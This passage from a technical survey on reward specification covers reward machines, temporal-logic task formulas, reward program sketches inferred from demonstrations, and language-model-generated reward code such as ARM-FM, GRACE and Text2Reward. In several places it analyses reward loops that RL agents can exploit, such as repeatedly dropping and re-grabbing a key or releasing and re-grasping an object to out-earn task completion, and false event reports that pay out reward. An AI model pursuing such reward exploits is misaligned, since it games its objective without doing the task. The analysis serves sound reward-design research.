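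Readability is separate from length. Devidze and colleagues describe sparseness as a "proxy for ease of interpretability", and Devidze lists studies with human learners as future work. The proxy fails in the corridor, where `no_left` is non-zero in every state but readers understand it at once. ExpRD's reward for ROOM covers only six states, but each has four actions, so the reward can contain 24 different numbers whose purpose is hard to see without a map. Muslimani and colleagues' comparison of Hungry-Thirsty rewards showed that even a very short reward can mislead people.

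Researchers can test directly how well people understand a reward function. In a survey for *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff* (2023), participants saw a grid coloured by reward region, ranked its squares by importance and chose the path with the highest reward. A correct path shows that the participant can predict what the reward encourages, which a person checking for reward hacking also needs to do. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) proposed an experiment to test the hypothesis that explaining a reward through its features works better in simple domains, while explaining it through the resulting policy works better in complex ones.

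ExpRD's inputs include the original reward, a model of how the environment responds to each action, and the optimal policies with their values. A designer who has all this already knows the solution and could give the agent the policy instead of training it. The method makes more sense for its intended uses, such as educational games and surgical simulators, where a teacher knows the solution but a human learner still has to practise. For a robot task that nobody has programmed before, ExpRD automates the choice of which states to reward and by how much, but it assumes the designer has already solved the harder problem of finding an optimal policy.

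*Tiered Reward* (2022) makes a similar objection to shaping with the optimal value function. Computing that function requires solving the environment with a reward specified in advance, which the paper calls "circular logic in reward design". It proposes that the designer sort states into ranked tiers and choose any rewards that satisfy an inequality between the tiers. On several small tasks, these rewards led to faster learning than a step penalty, and using more tiers could speed up learning further. The designer doesn't have to know the optimal policy but must still judge which states are better than others, and each additional tier requires a finer judgement.

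Partial or approximate knowledge can also be enough. The coarse version of LINEK had only 40 states, and its solution still helped agents in the continuous task. In ROOM, shaping based on the hand-set bonuses required solving only the task those bonuses define, not the original one. With this shaping, learning the task took 146 episodes, whereas no agent had learned it from the unshaped reward. Language models, which later methods use to write rewards, are another source of rough knowledge about how a task might be solved.

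## Reward machines: compiling a symbolic task description into a reward

People often know the steps of a task and their order without knowing the best way to carry them out. A reward machine lets them write down just the steps. It is a finite automaton whose states track the agent's progress, and the agent receives rewards on the transitions between states. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018 and gave a fuller account in *Reward Machines* (2020).

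The running example is a grid world that represents an office. The agent moves up, down, left or right. It picks up coffee by entering a square with a coffee machine, delivers it by entering the office square, and breaks any decoration it steps on. The task is to fetch coffee and deliver it to the office without breaking a decoration.

### The task in logic and as a machine

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators about time to the ordinary "and", "not" and "if".

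| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| next p | p holds at the next step | next office: the agent enters the office on its next move |
| p until q | p holds at every step until q does | (not office) until coffee: the agent stays out of the office until it has coffee |
| eventually p | p holds now or at some later step | eventually coffee: the agent gets coffee at some point |
| always p | p holds now and at every later step | always (not decoration): the agent never breaks one |

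Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019), in *LTL and Beyond*, write the coffee task in a version of LTL for finite histories, where "final" is true only at the last step:

```
always (not decoration)
and eventually (coffee and eventually office)
and always (if coffee, then always (office exactly when final))
```

The agent receives a reward of 1 at any step where its history so far satisfies the formula. The nested "eventually" in the second line requires the agent to get the coffee before it reaches the office. The third line prevents the agent from receiving another 1 at every step after the delivery, when its history would still contain a delivery.

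The same task as a reward machine has two working states and an end state:

```python
def label(square):
    events = set()
    if square in COFFEE_SQUARES:
        events.add("coffee")
    if square in OFFICE_SQUARES:
        events.add("office")
    if square in DECORATION_SQUARES:
        events.add("decoration")
    return events

def reward_machine(u, events):      # returns the new state and the reward
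    if "decoration" in events:
        return "end", 0
    if u == "no_coffee" and "coffee" in events:
        return "has_coffee", 0
    if u == "has_coffee" and "office" in events:
        return "end", 1
    return u, 0
```

The first function, the labelling function, turns the raw state into the events that the machine reads. Here it only looks up a square, but in a game it might check for collisions, and on a robot it might have to recognize a cup in a camera image. Someone has to choose the events and write this function before the machine can run, so it makes up most of the environment interface.

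### Why the current state isn't enough

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives a short episode of the task in which the agent starts at square (4, 6) without coffee.

| Action | Square entered | Events | Machine state afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | (3, 6) | coffee | has_coffee | 0 |
| Right | (4, 6) | none | has_coffee | 0 |
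| Down | (4, 5) | none | has_coffee | 0 |
| Down | (4, 4) | office | end | 1 |

The last move, from (4, 5) to (4, 4), earns a reward of 1. An agent that walked straight down from the start would make the same move without coffee and should earn nothing. If the state is only the agent's position, a reward function based on the current move must give the same reward in both cases. If that reward is 1, the agent learns to skip the coffee, and if it is 0, the agent never gets a reward.

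The policy has the same problem. The agent is at (4, 6) twice, and it should go left the first time and down the second time. A policy whose only input is the position can't do this reliably.

Adding the machine's state to the agent's observation solves both problems. The grid has 12 × 9 = 108 squares, so the agent distinguishes 216 situations. In each, the reward for a move no longer depends on anything earlier, so an engineer can use any standard learning algorithm. The engineer could get the same result here by adding a "carrying coffee" variable to the state. The machine does this systematically, including for facts that no object in the environment records, such as whether the agent has already collected a one-time bonus for picking up the key in DoorKey.

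A reward machine has finite memory, so it can't count without limit. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that reward machines are as expressive as regular expressions, while LTL can also describe infinite behaviour, such as returning to a charging point infinitely often.

### Learning for every machine state at once

A learner that can read the machine can also learn from cases it did not experience. Suppose an agent without coffee walks into the office. An ordinary learner concludes that this is a poor way to get coffee. A learner with access to the machine and the labelling function can also work out that the same move would have earned 1 and ended the task if the agent had been carrying coffee, and it can learn from both cases.

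After every step, Toro Icarte and colleagues compute the reward and next machine state that the observed events would have produced from each machine state, and they give the learner one experience per machine state. These extra experiences are exact because the machine's state has no effect on how the agent moves through the grid. By the time the agent first finds coffee, it may already know the way to the office. The method needs an algorithm, such as Q-learning, that can learn from actions chosen for another purpose, and with a table of values it still converges to an optimal policy.

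This method learned faster in every domain tested than learners that also saw the machine's state but did not reuse experience. The gap was modest for a single office task and much larger in a Minecraft-like grid with ten crafting tasks, where plain Q-learning made little progress. In a third test, a simulated two-legged cheetah received a reward of 1,000 for each lap between two points. It completed about nine laps per episode with reuse, while the standard learner DDPG, without reuse, was no better than random after 30 million steps and three days of computation.

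Both learners in these comparisons receive the same reward, so the gain comes from giving the learner access to the reward program. This takes more computation because each step requires one update per machine state. Runs on the ten crafting tasks took 49 minutes instead of 1.3.

Reuse also helps only if the agent sometimes makes progress on one stage while attempting another. In a second cheetah task, the robot had to pass a line of checkpoints and got a reward only at the last one. Reuse gave unreliable results there. It worked better to have the agent learn a separate skill for each transition of the machine, with a bonus for completing it. But this method is short-sighted. In the office task, the agent goes to the nearest coffee machine even if another one is on a shorter route overall.

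### Guidance before the first delivery

The reward in the coffee task is sparse because the machine gives a reward only on delivery. Camacho and colleagues address this with potential-based shaping, computing the potential from the machine. They treat each transition as a single action and calculate the value of each state. With γ = 0.9, the value is 1 for having coffee, 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for not having it, and 0 for the end state. Each state's potential is the negative of its value.

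Under the shaping formula, an agent then earns 0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.9 = 0.09 per step without coffee and 0.1 per step with it. An agent that steps on a decoration without coffee earns 0.9 at once. Wandering forever without coffee is worth the same, 0.09/(1 − 0.9) = 0.9, but the immediate reward can mislead an agent early in training, as Khabibullaev and Dandekar's straight-line potential did with the lava.

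Shaping sped up learning in both grid worlds. It gave no benefit in a continuous world where the agent had to touch moving balls in a set order, and in Toro Icarte and colleagues' later tests it worsened learning there when the agent trained on several tasks. The potential is the same in every square, so it doesn't indicate where the coffee is.

### Compiling from logic

Designers can generate the machine from a formal specification instead of drawing it by hand. Camacho and colleagues start from a list of formulas, each with a reward. Existing software first turns each formula into an automaton that accepts exactly the histories satisfying the formula. A second step combines the automata into one machine that runs them in parallel and gives a formula's reward whenever its automaton accepts. The same method works for regular expressions and several other formal languages, so one learning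 algorithm can be used for all of them.

In the worst case, the automaton grows doubly exponentially with the length n of the formula, roughly as 2 to the power 2ⁿ. Combining automata also multiplies their sizes, so ten automata with four states each could produce a machine with 4¹⁰, or about a million, states. Reusing experience for every state would then be impractical. Camacho and colleagues reply that the translation tools work well in practice, and the machines in these experiments are small. This is reassuring for tasks with a handful of steps, but not for a long list of separate requirements.

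SPECTRL is a more restricted language that makes the reward denser. Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2020), in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, built it from four constructions: achieve a condition, do so while ensuring another condition, do one task after another, or do either of two tasks. The coffee task becomes

```
achieve (reach coffee; reach office) ensuring (avoid decorations)
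```

For each basic condition, the user writes a true-or-false test and a number that is positive when the condition holds. For "reach", the number can be 1 minus the distance to the target, and for "avoid", it can be the distance to the obstacle. The compiler produces an automaton with registers that store these numbers. Suppose a robot passes within 0.4 of the coffee, stops 0.2 from the office and never comes closer than 0.3 to a decoration. The registers hold 0.6, 0.8 and 0.3, and the reward is the smallest of these, 0.3. The robot can raise the reward by staying farther from the decorations.

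Unfinished attempts get partial credit for the stages they complete and for how close they come to the next one. If the closeness measure always lies between −C and C, each completed stage adds 2C, so an attempt that reaches a later stage never scores below one that stopped earlier. Finished attempts always score highest.

Jothimurugan and colleagues tested SPECTRL on seven navigation tasks with up to five targets in sequence and an obstacle directly between the start and the first target. They report success rates of at least 97% on every task, but their learning curves omit the best and worst of five runs, and one run in five fell short on the two longest tasks. Without partial credit, the agent learned only if it completed the whole task by chance. Two competing methods did poorly on the longer sequences, partly because their policies used only the current state and had no memory. *DistSPECTRL*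 (2022) notes that SPECTRL scores whole trajectories and that it isn't obvious how to use it with common algorithms such as PPO.

### When the labelling function is wrong

All these methods assumed that the labelling function makes no mistakes. If it falsely reports coffee even once, the machine moves to `has_coffee`, and the agent can then collect the reward without any coffee. Toro Icarte and colleagues listed this as an open problem, and two papers from 2026 offer solutions.

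Parac and colleagues learn the reward machine from unreliable event reports. They keep a probability for each machine state and learn a new machine whenever the agent produces a history that the current machine probably misclassifies. Agents trained this way did about as well as agents with handwritten machines and better than those that used a recurrent neural network as memory. People still choose the events and provide the detectors, and the environment must report whether each episode ended in success or failure.

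Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026), in *RM-VLM*, also replace the handwritten labelling function. A language model writes the machine, and a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, decides which events hold in each picture. Their method also tracks probabilities. Suppose the agent reaches coffee on 2% of steps, and the detector reports coffee on 90% of those steps and on 5% of the others. After one report, the probability that the agent has coffee is

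0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 0.27.

If fetching coffee has a reward of 0.2, a false alarm now gives the agent about 0.05 instead of the full amount.

In grid navigation, robotic manipulation and 3D object collection, this approach had higher success rates than other methods that take rewards from vision-language models. It still requires some labelling, because the researchers estimate the detector's error rates by comparing its answers with correct labels on a sample of trajectories. Someone also has to describe the environment's physical constraints in words.

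### Machines written by language models

*ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write both the reward machine and the labelling code from a task description. A second model criticizes each draft, and a person can intervene. For DoorKey, GPT-4o produced a machine that gives rewards of 0.2 for getting the key, 0.3 for opening the door and 1 for reaching the goal. It subtracts 0.2 if the agent loses the key before opening the door, which prevents the agent from accumulating reward by repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up.

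With these rewards, a standard learner outperformed the same learner without them on every DoorKey grid size. It also solved three longer puzzles on which every competing method failed, including a method that added a curiosity bonus. In a Minecraft-like 3D world, a learner with a generated reward machine gathered wood, stone and iron and then mined a diamond, while the same algorithm without the machine made almost no progress. Each result averages only three runs.

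There is some evidence that a trained policy can transfer to new tasks. The policy receives a numerical encoding of a sentence describing the current step, such as "pick up a blue key". In a single demonstration within one family of grid worlds, an agent trained on two tasks solved a third without further training when it received a new machine made of familiar steps.

People corrected the machines in three of the seven groups of tasks. One machine did not cover the possibility of dropping the key, and another had too few intermediate rewards. In the robot tasks, the rewards led the arm to grasp the object and stop, so a person rescaled them. A person had also listed the variables that the labelling code could read, such as `env.carrying`. Nobody intervened for 1,000 further tasks, but a language model graded those machines. Larger models did better.

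The published machines still contain errors. Creus Castanyer and colleagues state that none of them has a loop with positive total reward, but the robot machine does, and a review by two models and a person missed it. The robot receives 0.2 for approaching the object and 0.4 for grasping it, then loses 0.4 for letting go, which returns the machine to its start. Each round therefore adds 0.2, and fifteen rounds add 3.0, more than the 2.9 reward for completing the task. A penalty of 0.6 for letting go would bring the total for each round to zero. The loop did not ruin training, since the robots mostly did better with this machine than with the sparse reward alone.

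In a puzzle with two locked doors, the machine gives a reward of 0.3 for entering the last room and 1 for picking up the ball inside. But entering the room already moves the machine to its final state, so the agent will hardly ever receive the 1. The method also adds the environment's own reward to the machine's, which can hide a mistake like this.

### Formulas written by language models

Other researchers have language models translate English into LTL, which existing tools can compile, but a grammatical formula can still mean the wrong thing. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) presents a specialized translator whose formulas were grammatical 93.7% of the time but matched the intended meaning only 27.8% of the time. Older general models did worse, with GPT-4o at 14.7% after seeing five examples. Of the translator's formulas, 86.2% passed automatic checks that they were grammatical, could be satisfied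 and weren't trivially true, so at least 58% of its formulas passed every check and were still wrong.

Results depend heavily on the test. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), newer models translated most requirements perfectly or almost perfectly. The remaining errors followed patterns. Several models reversed the direction of an "if" statement, and models often left out half of a rule that only the caller may talk while others listen.

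Reversing an "if" in a task formula can change what an agent learns. Camacho and colleagues translate "if it's night time, stay in the shed until daylight" as always (if night, then in the shed). The reversed formula, always (if in the shed, then night), allows the agent to stay outside all night and forbids it from being in the shed by day.

*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) found that translation success falls as the formula and its automaton grow, while the length of the English text has a less consistent effect. Models also have trouble connecting phrases to the right events, according to *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025). *LTLGuard* (2026) reports that small models do better when they are restricted to valid grammar and shown relevant examples, but neither technique can fix an unclear description.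 No version of its system correctly translated a test requirement containing the phrase "if is exceeds, it allow two timestamps to recover".

A formula can also serve as the task metric, since the share of episodes that satisfy it is a natural success rate. This saves the designer from writing a separate metric but removes an independent check. If the designer reverses the "if" in the formula, an agent that avoids the shed day and night scores 100%. To catch the error, someone has to watch the agent or compare the formula with a few example histories they have judged themselves.

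## Partial reward programs completed from demonstrations

A reward machine records the events of a task and their order, but someone still has to choose the reward on each transition. Zhou and Li proposed leaving those numbers blank and inferring them from recordings of an expert doing the task. A person writes a sketch, which is a program with missing values called holes. Both terms come from program synthesis, where software completes a partly written program. A sketch can use counters, conditions on past events and anything else a programming language offers, so a reward machine is a special case.

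### The DoorKey sketch

The sketch for DoorKey has five holes, here named h1 to h5. In Python it amounts to this:

```python
def reward(event, history, h1, h2, h3, h4, h5):
    # history lists all events so far, including this one
    unlocked = "unlock_door" in history
    if event == "reach_goal":
        return h1
    if event == "unlock_door":
        return h2
    if event == "close_door":
        total = h2 + h3 * history.count("close_door")
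        return h3 if total >= 0 else 0
    if event == "pick_up_key":
        return 0 if unlocked else h4
    if event == "drop_key":
        return 0 if unlocked else h5
    return 0
```

The reward program penalizes the agent for closing the door, but the total penalty stays below the reward for unlocking it. This limit keeps the agent from learning to avoid the door.

The person also writes symbolic constraints, which are inequalities that the hole values must satisfy.

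| Constraint | Purpose |
|---|---|
| h1 is at least as large as every other value | Reaching the goal earns the most |
| h2 is at least as large as h3, h4 and h5 | Unlocking the door comes second |
| h4 + h5 ≤ 0 | Picking up and dropping the unused key earns nothing overall |
| h3 ≤ 0 | Closing the door never earns a reward |
| h2 + h3 ≤ 0 | The penalty for closing the door stays mild |

The third constraint rules out the key loop. The last constraint, as published, makes the penalty at least as large as the reward for unlocking, which is the opposite of what Zhou and Li intend. The sketch then cancels the penalty from the first closing onwards, unless the two values are equal. The inequality is probably a misprint for h2 + h3 ≥ 0, but it shows that constraints can contain mistakes too.

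### Inferring the numbers

Zhou and Li assume that an expert favours trajectories with a high total reward. If two trajectories are equally likely to arise by chance and one earns 1 more unit of reward, the expert is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely to follow the higher-reward one. They look for values for the program's holes under which this rule reproduces the demonstrations.

Ordinary gradient descent, which would adjust each hole slightly in whichever direction improves the match, isn't reliable here because holes also appear inside conditions. Suppose unlocking the door earns a reward of 1 and closing it carries a penalty of 0.33. An agent that keeps closing the door incurs the penalty three times, for a total of 0.99, before the sketch cancels it. If the penalty is 0.34, the agent incurs it only twice, for a total of 0.68. The slightly higher penalty reduces the total, and the derivative at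 0.33 doesn't reflect this jump.

The method therefore learns a probability distribution over hole values. A small neural network, the sampler, outputs a mean and a variance for each hole. Small changes to the sampler change the probability of each program smoothly, even though the programs themselves contain jumps. Training repeats five steps:

1. The agent plays some episodes with its current policy.
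2. The likeliest program, which uses the mean for every hole, scores these episodes, and the agent updates its policy.
3. The sampler draws 16 sets of hole values, and the 16 resulting programs score the same episodes.
4. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the expert's trajectories from those the programs favour.
5. The sampler shifts towards hole values whose programs make the discriminator guess wrong.

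The discriminator assigns its own reward f to each step. If a program gives the step a reward of l, the estimated probability that the step came from the expert is eᶠ/(eᶠ + eˡ). Suppose f is 2 when the expert unlocks the door, and the program's reward for that step is h2. With h2 = 0, the probability is 0.88, and the discriminator is usually right. With h2 = 2, the probability is 0.5, and the discriminator can't tell whether the step came from the expert, so training pushes the sampler to raise h2.

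Step 4 depends on how an agent would behave under each of the 16 programs. Training 16 policies would be slow, so Zhou and Li reuse the episodes from step 1 and weight them for each program. Each episode's weight is e to the power of its total reward under the program, divided by its probability under the current policy. A program that rewards juggling the key gives juggling episodes a large weight. The discriminator easily distinguishes these episodes from the expert's, so the sampler becomes less likely to choose that program.

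Zhou and Li add a term to step 5 that imposes a very large penalty if the means of the sampler's normal distributions violate a constraint. They check only the means because a normal distribution gives every number some probability, so strictly requiring that violating programs have probability zero, as they should in principle, would reject every possible sampler. The constraints are linear inequalities, so ordinary gradients can move the means back into the permitted range.

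### Results in three mazes

Zhou and Li tested the method on DoorKey and two harder MiniGrid tasks. In KeyCorridor, the agent searches several rooms for a key, unlocks another room and picks up a ball. In ObstructedMaze, keys are inside boxes and other balls block the locked doors. The agent can carry only one object at a time.

| Task | Holes | Demonstrations needed | Inferred in | Reused in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
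| DoorKey | 5 | 1 | 8 × 8 grid | 16 × 16 grid |
| KeyCorridor | 8 | 1 | 7 × 7 grid | 10 × 10 and 16 × 16 grids |
| ObstructedMaze | 12 | About 6 | 2 rooms | 9 rooms |

In all three tasks, agents reached high performance in fewer environment steps than with the default sparse reward. In the two harder tasks, they also needed fewer steps than AGAC, a learning algorithm that has built-in incentives to explore and had the best previous results on those tasks. The step counts include the search for hole values, because the agent and the sampler learn at the same time.

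The main experiments used ten demonstrations. Cutting these to one made no difference in DoorKey or KeyCorridor, but performance in ObstructedMaze fell sharply with fewer than six. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Zhou and Li, 2022), a follow-up with a different inference method, needed only one demonstration in each of the three tasks.

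They also compared their method with GAIL and GAN-GCL, which learn a reward from demonstrations using a neural network alone. Both had returns close to zero in all three mazes. This is mostly evidence for the value of the sketch, because GAIL and GAN-GCL had the same demonstrations but no specification that keys and doors matter and no code to detect events involving them.

The inferred programs also sped up learning in larger mazes, where the sampler had never run. KeyCorridor was a fairly easy test, because all three mazes have three rows of rooms and differ only in room size. The KeyCorridor sketch rewards the agent for opening new doors until the total would exceed the reward for finding the key, so the reward values determine how many doors are worth opening. Zhou and Li expect the sketch to transfer only if the number of doors doesn't change much. ObstructedMaze is a stronger test because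 it goes from two rooms to nine.

### Numbers, constraints and structure

To test whether the inferred values mattered, Zhou and Li filled the holes with random values that satisfied the constraints, using three sets per task. In the large DoorKey maze, agents still learned faster than with the default reward, though not as fast as with the inferred values. In the 10 × 10 KeyCorridor maze, they learned more slowly than with the default reward. In the nine-room maze, they kept up at first and then got worse. A sensible program structure and constraints were therefore not enough to ensure faster learning than with the default reward.

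Hand-picked reward values can also fail. In the follow-up, Zhou and Li wrote a reward machine for KeyCorridor and chose its values by hand. Agents trained with it learned nothing in 5 million steps. With the same values but added counters for events such as opening doors, agents made some progress. Changing two of the eight values by 0.1 each helped further, and the inferred values worked best. Two attempts by hand are a weak baseline, though, and more hand-tuning might have matched the inferred values.

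The constraints matter more in harder tasks. Without any, the method solved DoorKey in about as many steps as the default reward needed, but it failed in the other two mazes. Zhou and Li also tried keeping only the constraints on signs, such as "dropping an unused key earns at most 0", and removing every comparison between holes. In 2021 this made training in KeyCorridor less stable. In 2022 it worked as well as the full set of constraints and needed fewer steps, perhaps because the comparisons had excluded some good values. This result is encouraging because signs are easier to write than comparisons, but signs don't rule out the key loop, so the demonstrations have to.

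Most of the remaining work is writing the sketch. The KeyCorridor sketch stores the position of every door the agent has opened, so that it rewards the agent only once per door. The ObstructedMaze sketch also revises past rewards. When the agent unlocks a door, the program cancels all rewards since the previous unlocking, then rewards only the steps that helped, such as opening the box that held the right key. Zhou and Li wrote three versions of this sketch. In the follow-up they again had several versions, and chose one for the nine-room maze. They leave reducing this effort to future work and don't report how long the sketches took to write.

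### Language models that write the structure

In *ELEMENTAL* (Chen, Moorman and Gombolay, 2024), a vision-language model generates the structure of the reward function. The model takes the environment's code, a sentence describing the task and pictures of a demonstration, and outputs a list of features, such as a robot's forward speed. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, and the demonstrations determine the weights.

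A simple update is enough because no weight appears inside a condition. Suppose the features are speed and smoothness, each with a weight of 0.5. Over an episode, the expert totals 10 for speed and 4 for smoothness, while the agent totals 6 for each. The differences are 4 and −2, or 0.67 and −0.33 after scaling. With a step size of 0.3, the weights become 0.7 and 0.4, which rescale to 0.64 and 0.36. The agent trains on the new reward, and the comparison repeats. The language model later receives the remaining differences and revises its features.

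With five demonstrations per task, this method beat Eureka on eight of nine simulated robot tasks. Its average improvement across all nine was 42%, but Chen and colleagues counted one task as a 100% improvement because Eureka never produced working code for it. Each score is the best of three runs. The method took 168 minutes per task, compared with 68 for Eureka.

The gain seems to come largely from the fitted weights. When the researchers showed the language model pictures of failed attempts, such as a falling robot, but still fitted the weights to the real demonstrations, the method beat Eureka on six of the nine tasks. The pictures did matter for opening a cabinet, where the method scored 0.36 with the right pictures and 0 with the wrong ones.

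ELEMENTAL reads exact positions and speeds from a simulator. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that such variables are often noisy, incomplete or unavailable on a real robot. FLORA, a system built for real robots (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Pixels*), instead tracks points on the gripper and objects in camera images. A person or an object detector marks the relevant objects once per type of task.

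FLORA is also closer to the original idea of sketches and holes. A language model writes a program with thresholds and weights, and Bayesian optimization tunes these numbers on three demonstrations, using earlier trials to choose which values to test next. Two more demonstrations are used to check whether the program generalizes. Programs score higher when they identify the current stage correctly and their output rises as the demonstration proceeds. The search needs no environment steps.

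The program's output serves as a potential for reward shaping. Xu and colleagues add a memory of the highest milestone reached, so that a robot that drops an object at the last moment keeps credit for lifting it. They prove that this preserves the optimal policies. But when a task ends, the potential must return to zero, as Grześ showed, and the robot then loses its milestone credit.

After 20 minutes of training with FLORA's rewards, a real robot arm opened a box and inserted a peg in all 20 attempts at each task. With ReWiND, a reward model trained on a large collection of robot data, the arm opened the box 8 times and inserted the peg 5 times. After an hour of training, it unscrewed a light bulb in 9 of 20 attempts with FLORA's rewards and in none with the other rewards. The researchers then reused FLORA's box reward unchanged to train policies after moving the box, turning the camera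 or using a different box. After 30 minutes, the arm succeeded in 15 to 20 of 20 attempts in each case, compared with 0 to 10 for ReWiND.

Xu and colleagues also replaced the program with a neural network that had the same inputs and training objective. On successful attempts, the network's output rose with time slightly more consistently than the program's (a correlation of 0.99 against 0.97). But the network was worse at ranking a mixture of successful, partly successful and random attempts (0.60 against 0.80). The demonstrations contained no failures, and the program's structure apparently made up for some of that missing information.

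### Whole programs from demonstrations

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the entire reward program, including the numbers. The model is given states from expert and random trajectories and drafts programs meant to score the expert's states higher. An evolutionary search keeps the best drafts and prompts the model to revise them, using the states they score incorrectly. One early draft gave yellow the same colour code as purple and had no case for boxes, and later revisions fixed both errors. Agents can also train on the best program, and their trajectories then serve as new negative examples.

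The researchers tested GRACE on BabyAI, a set of grid tasks built on MiniGrid. The table gives success rates after 10 million steps.

| Task | True sparse reward | GAIL, 2,000 demonstrations | GRACE, 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Open a door at a given location | 0.39 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Open the door that matches the key | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
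| Swap two balls between rooms | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Many tasks with one reward | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |

GRACE had no written description of the environment, but its positive examples showed which states were goals. The researchers counted only the last state of each expert trajectory as a positive example, since these episodes end on success. The reward program that covers many tasks also reads each task's instruction.

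Separating good states from bad ones doesn't guarantee a useful reward. An early program for the two-door task classified the states correctly, but agents trained on it got stuck. Agents learned the task after the researchers asked the model to make the reward rise steadily along the expert's path.

Some programs also missed part of the task. In the task with two doors, GRACE's programs often left out the order in which the agent should open them. This isn't surprising, because the final state looks the same in either order. In the task with two balls, the programs sometimes rewarded picking up the balls and dropping them anywhere. Sapora and colleagues note that a suitable negative example easily fixes such errors, but first someone has to notice the error, or agents have to train on the faulty reward and expose it.

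Demonstrations also take work to produce, which these experiments mostly avoid. GRACE's BabyAI demonstrations came from a program that solves BabyAI optimally, ELEMENTAL's came from policies already trained by reinforcement learning, and those for FLORA's simulated tasks came from scripted controllers. A person may have to demonstrate a new task, as people did for the phone recordings that GRACE used to infer rewards for setting timers and running a stopwatch.

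A demonstration also shows only one way to do a task, and a program inferred from it may reject other ways. *CORE* (Wang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for agents that operate websites and Android apps. A language model picks out the key steps of a demonstration and writes a short check for each, such as whether the agent clicked "Add to Wish List". If an agent passes only some of the checks but still completes the task, the model writes checks for the new route and adds them as an alternative. The environment has to report whether the task succeeded, so a person still has to supply a task metric.

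## Language to Rewards and Text2Reward: from a sentence to reward code

People can often describe a task that they can't demonstrate. Two research groups used the language model GPT-4 to turn such descriptions into reward code without demonstrations or trial runs. In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi et al., 2023), the model fills in the parameters of reward terms that people wrote. In *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao et al., 2023), it writes the whole reward program. Both groups asked a robot to turn on a faucet, so we can follow the same task through both systems.

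### Filling in a template

Language to Rewards uses two prompts. In response to the first, the model describes the motion by completing a form. For a robot arm with a human-like hand, the form has one line for the object the palm should approach and another for two objects that should end up close together. Optional lines cover rotating or lifting an object and opening or closing a drawer or faucet. In a suitable answer to the instruction "Turn on faucet", the palm should move to the faucet handle and the faucet should be open.

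The second prompt asks the model to translate the completed form into calls to ready-made functions. One of the published outputs is, without its comments:

```python
reset_reward()
set_l2_distance_reward("palm", "faucet_handle")
set_joint_fraction_reward("faucet", 1)
execute_plan(2)
```

The second line penalizes the distance d between palm and handle, in metres. The third penalizes the difference between 1 (fully open) and the fraction q by which the faucet is open. With the published default weights, the reward is

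−5d² − 10(1 − q)².

The reward is −10.8 when the hand is 40 cm from a closed faucet, −10 when the hand touches the handle, and −2.5 when the hand is on the handle and the faucet is half open.

Language to Rewards gives the reward code to a planner called MuJoCo MPC instead of training a policy. The planner simulates short sequences of actions, carries out the start of the best one and plans again from the new state. Users see the resulting motion at once, but someone has to build a simulation of the robot and its surroundings accurate enough to plan with.

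When Yu and colleagues left out the first prompt, one sample for the faucet task contained only the `set_joint_fraction_reward` term. The reward is then −10 wherever the hand is, so it doesn't encourage the robot to move its hand towards the handle. The model often made the same omission in the drawer-opening task.

Yu and colleagues tested nine tasks on a simulated four-legged robot and eight on the arm, with ten generated programs per task and 50 runs per program. They report that the system reliably handled 90% of the tasks, compared with 50% for Code-as-Policies, in which a language model writes code that calls ready-made movements. The 90% probably applies to a user who can try several programs, because they counted a task as solved if the best of the generated programs solved it. The 50% also depends on the ready-made movements, and each robot had only three. They did not compare their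 rewards with ones that experts had tuned for each task.

For most tasks, the planner succeeded almost every time once it had a suitable reward, so most failures came from the generated code. Standing on two legs and setting a banana upright were harder for the planner itself.

### Writing the whole program

Text2Reward gives the model a compact description of the environment as Python classes. One class describes the robot, with its fingers and gripper, and others describe objects, with their positions, velocities and surfaces. The prompt also lists the usual parts of a reward for handling objects, including the gripper's distance from the object, the object's distance from its goal state and a penalty for large actions.

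The faucet instruction is more explicit than the one in Language to Rewards, because it adds that the task is finished when the handle's joint position exceeds a target value. This is a shortened version of the program that GPT-4 wrote, with some variables renamed:

```python
def compute_dense_reward(self, action):
    handle = self.faucet.handle
    surface = handle.get_world_pcd()     # points on the handle
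    left = cdist([self.robot.lfinger.pose.p], surface).min()
    right = cdist([self.robot.rfinger.pose.p], surface).min()
    still_to_turn = max(0, handle.target_qpos - handle.qpos)
    grasped = self.robot.check_grasp(handle)

    reward = -0.1 * max(left, right)
    reward += 0.2 * grasped
    reward -= 0.7 * still_to_turn
    reward -= 0.01 * np.linalg.norm(action)
    if grasped and still_to_turn == 0:
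        reward += 0.1
    return reward
```

The program follows the prompt's list closely and adds a bonus for grasping the handle. An agent then trains on this reward with a standard algorithm, PPO or SAC.

The table sets out what people contributed to each system, using the six parts of specification effort.

| Part of the work | Language to Rewards | Text2Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the task | Usually one short sentence | One or two sentences, sometimes with the success condition |
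| Exposing state variables | Named objects and joints behind ready-made functions | Commented classes for the robot and objects |
| Choosing events and structure | People write 5 kinds of reward term for the arm and 11 for the four-legged robot, and the model selects from them | The model writes the structure, with a list of typical parts and sometimes an expert's example |
| Setting magnitudes | People set the weights, and the model sets targets such as heights and speeds | The model sets all the numbers |
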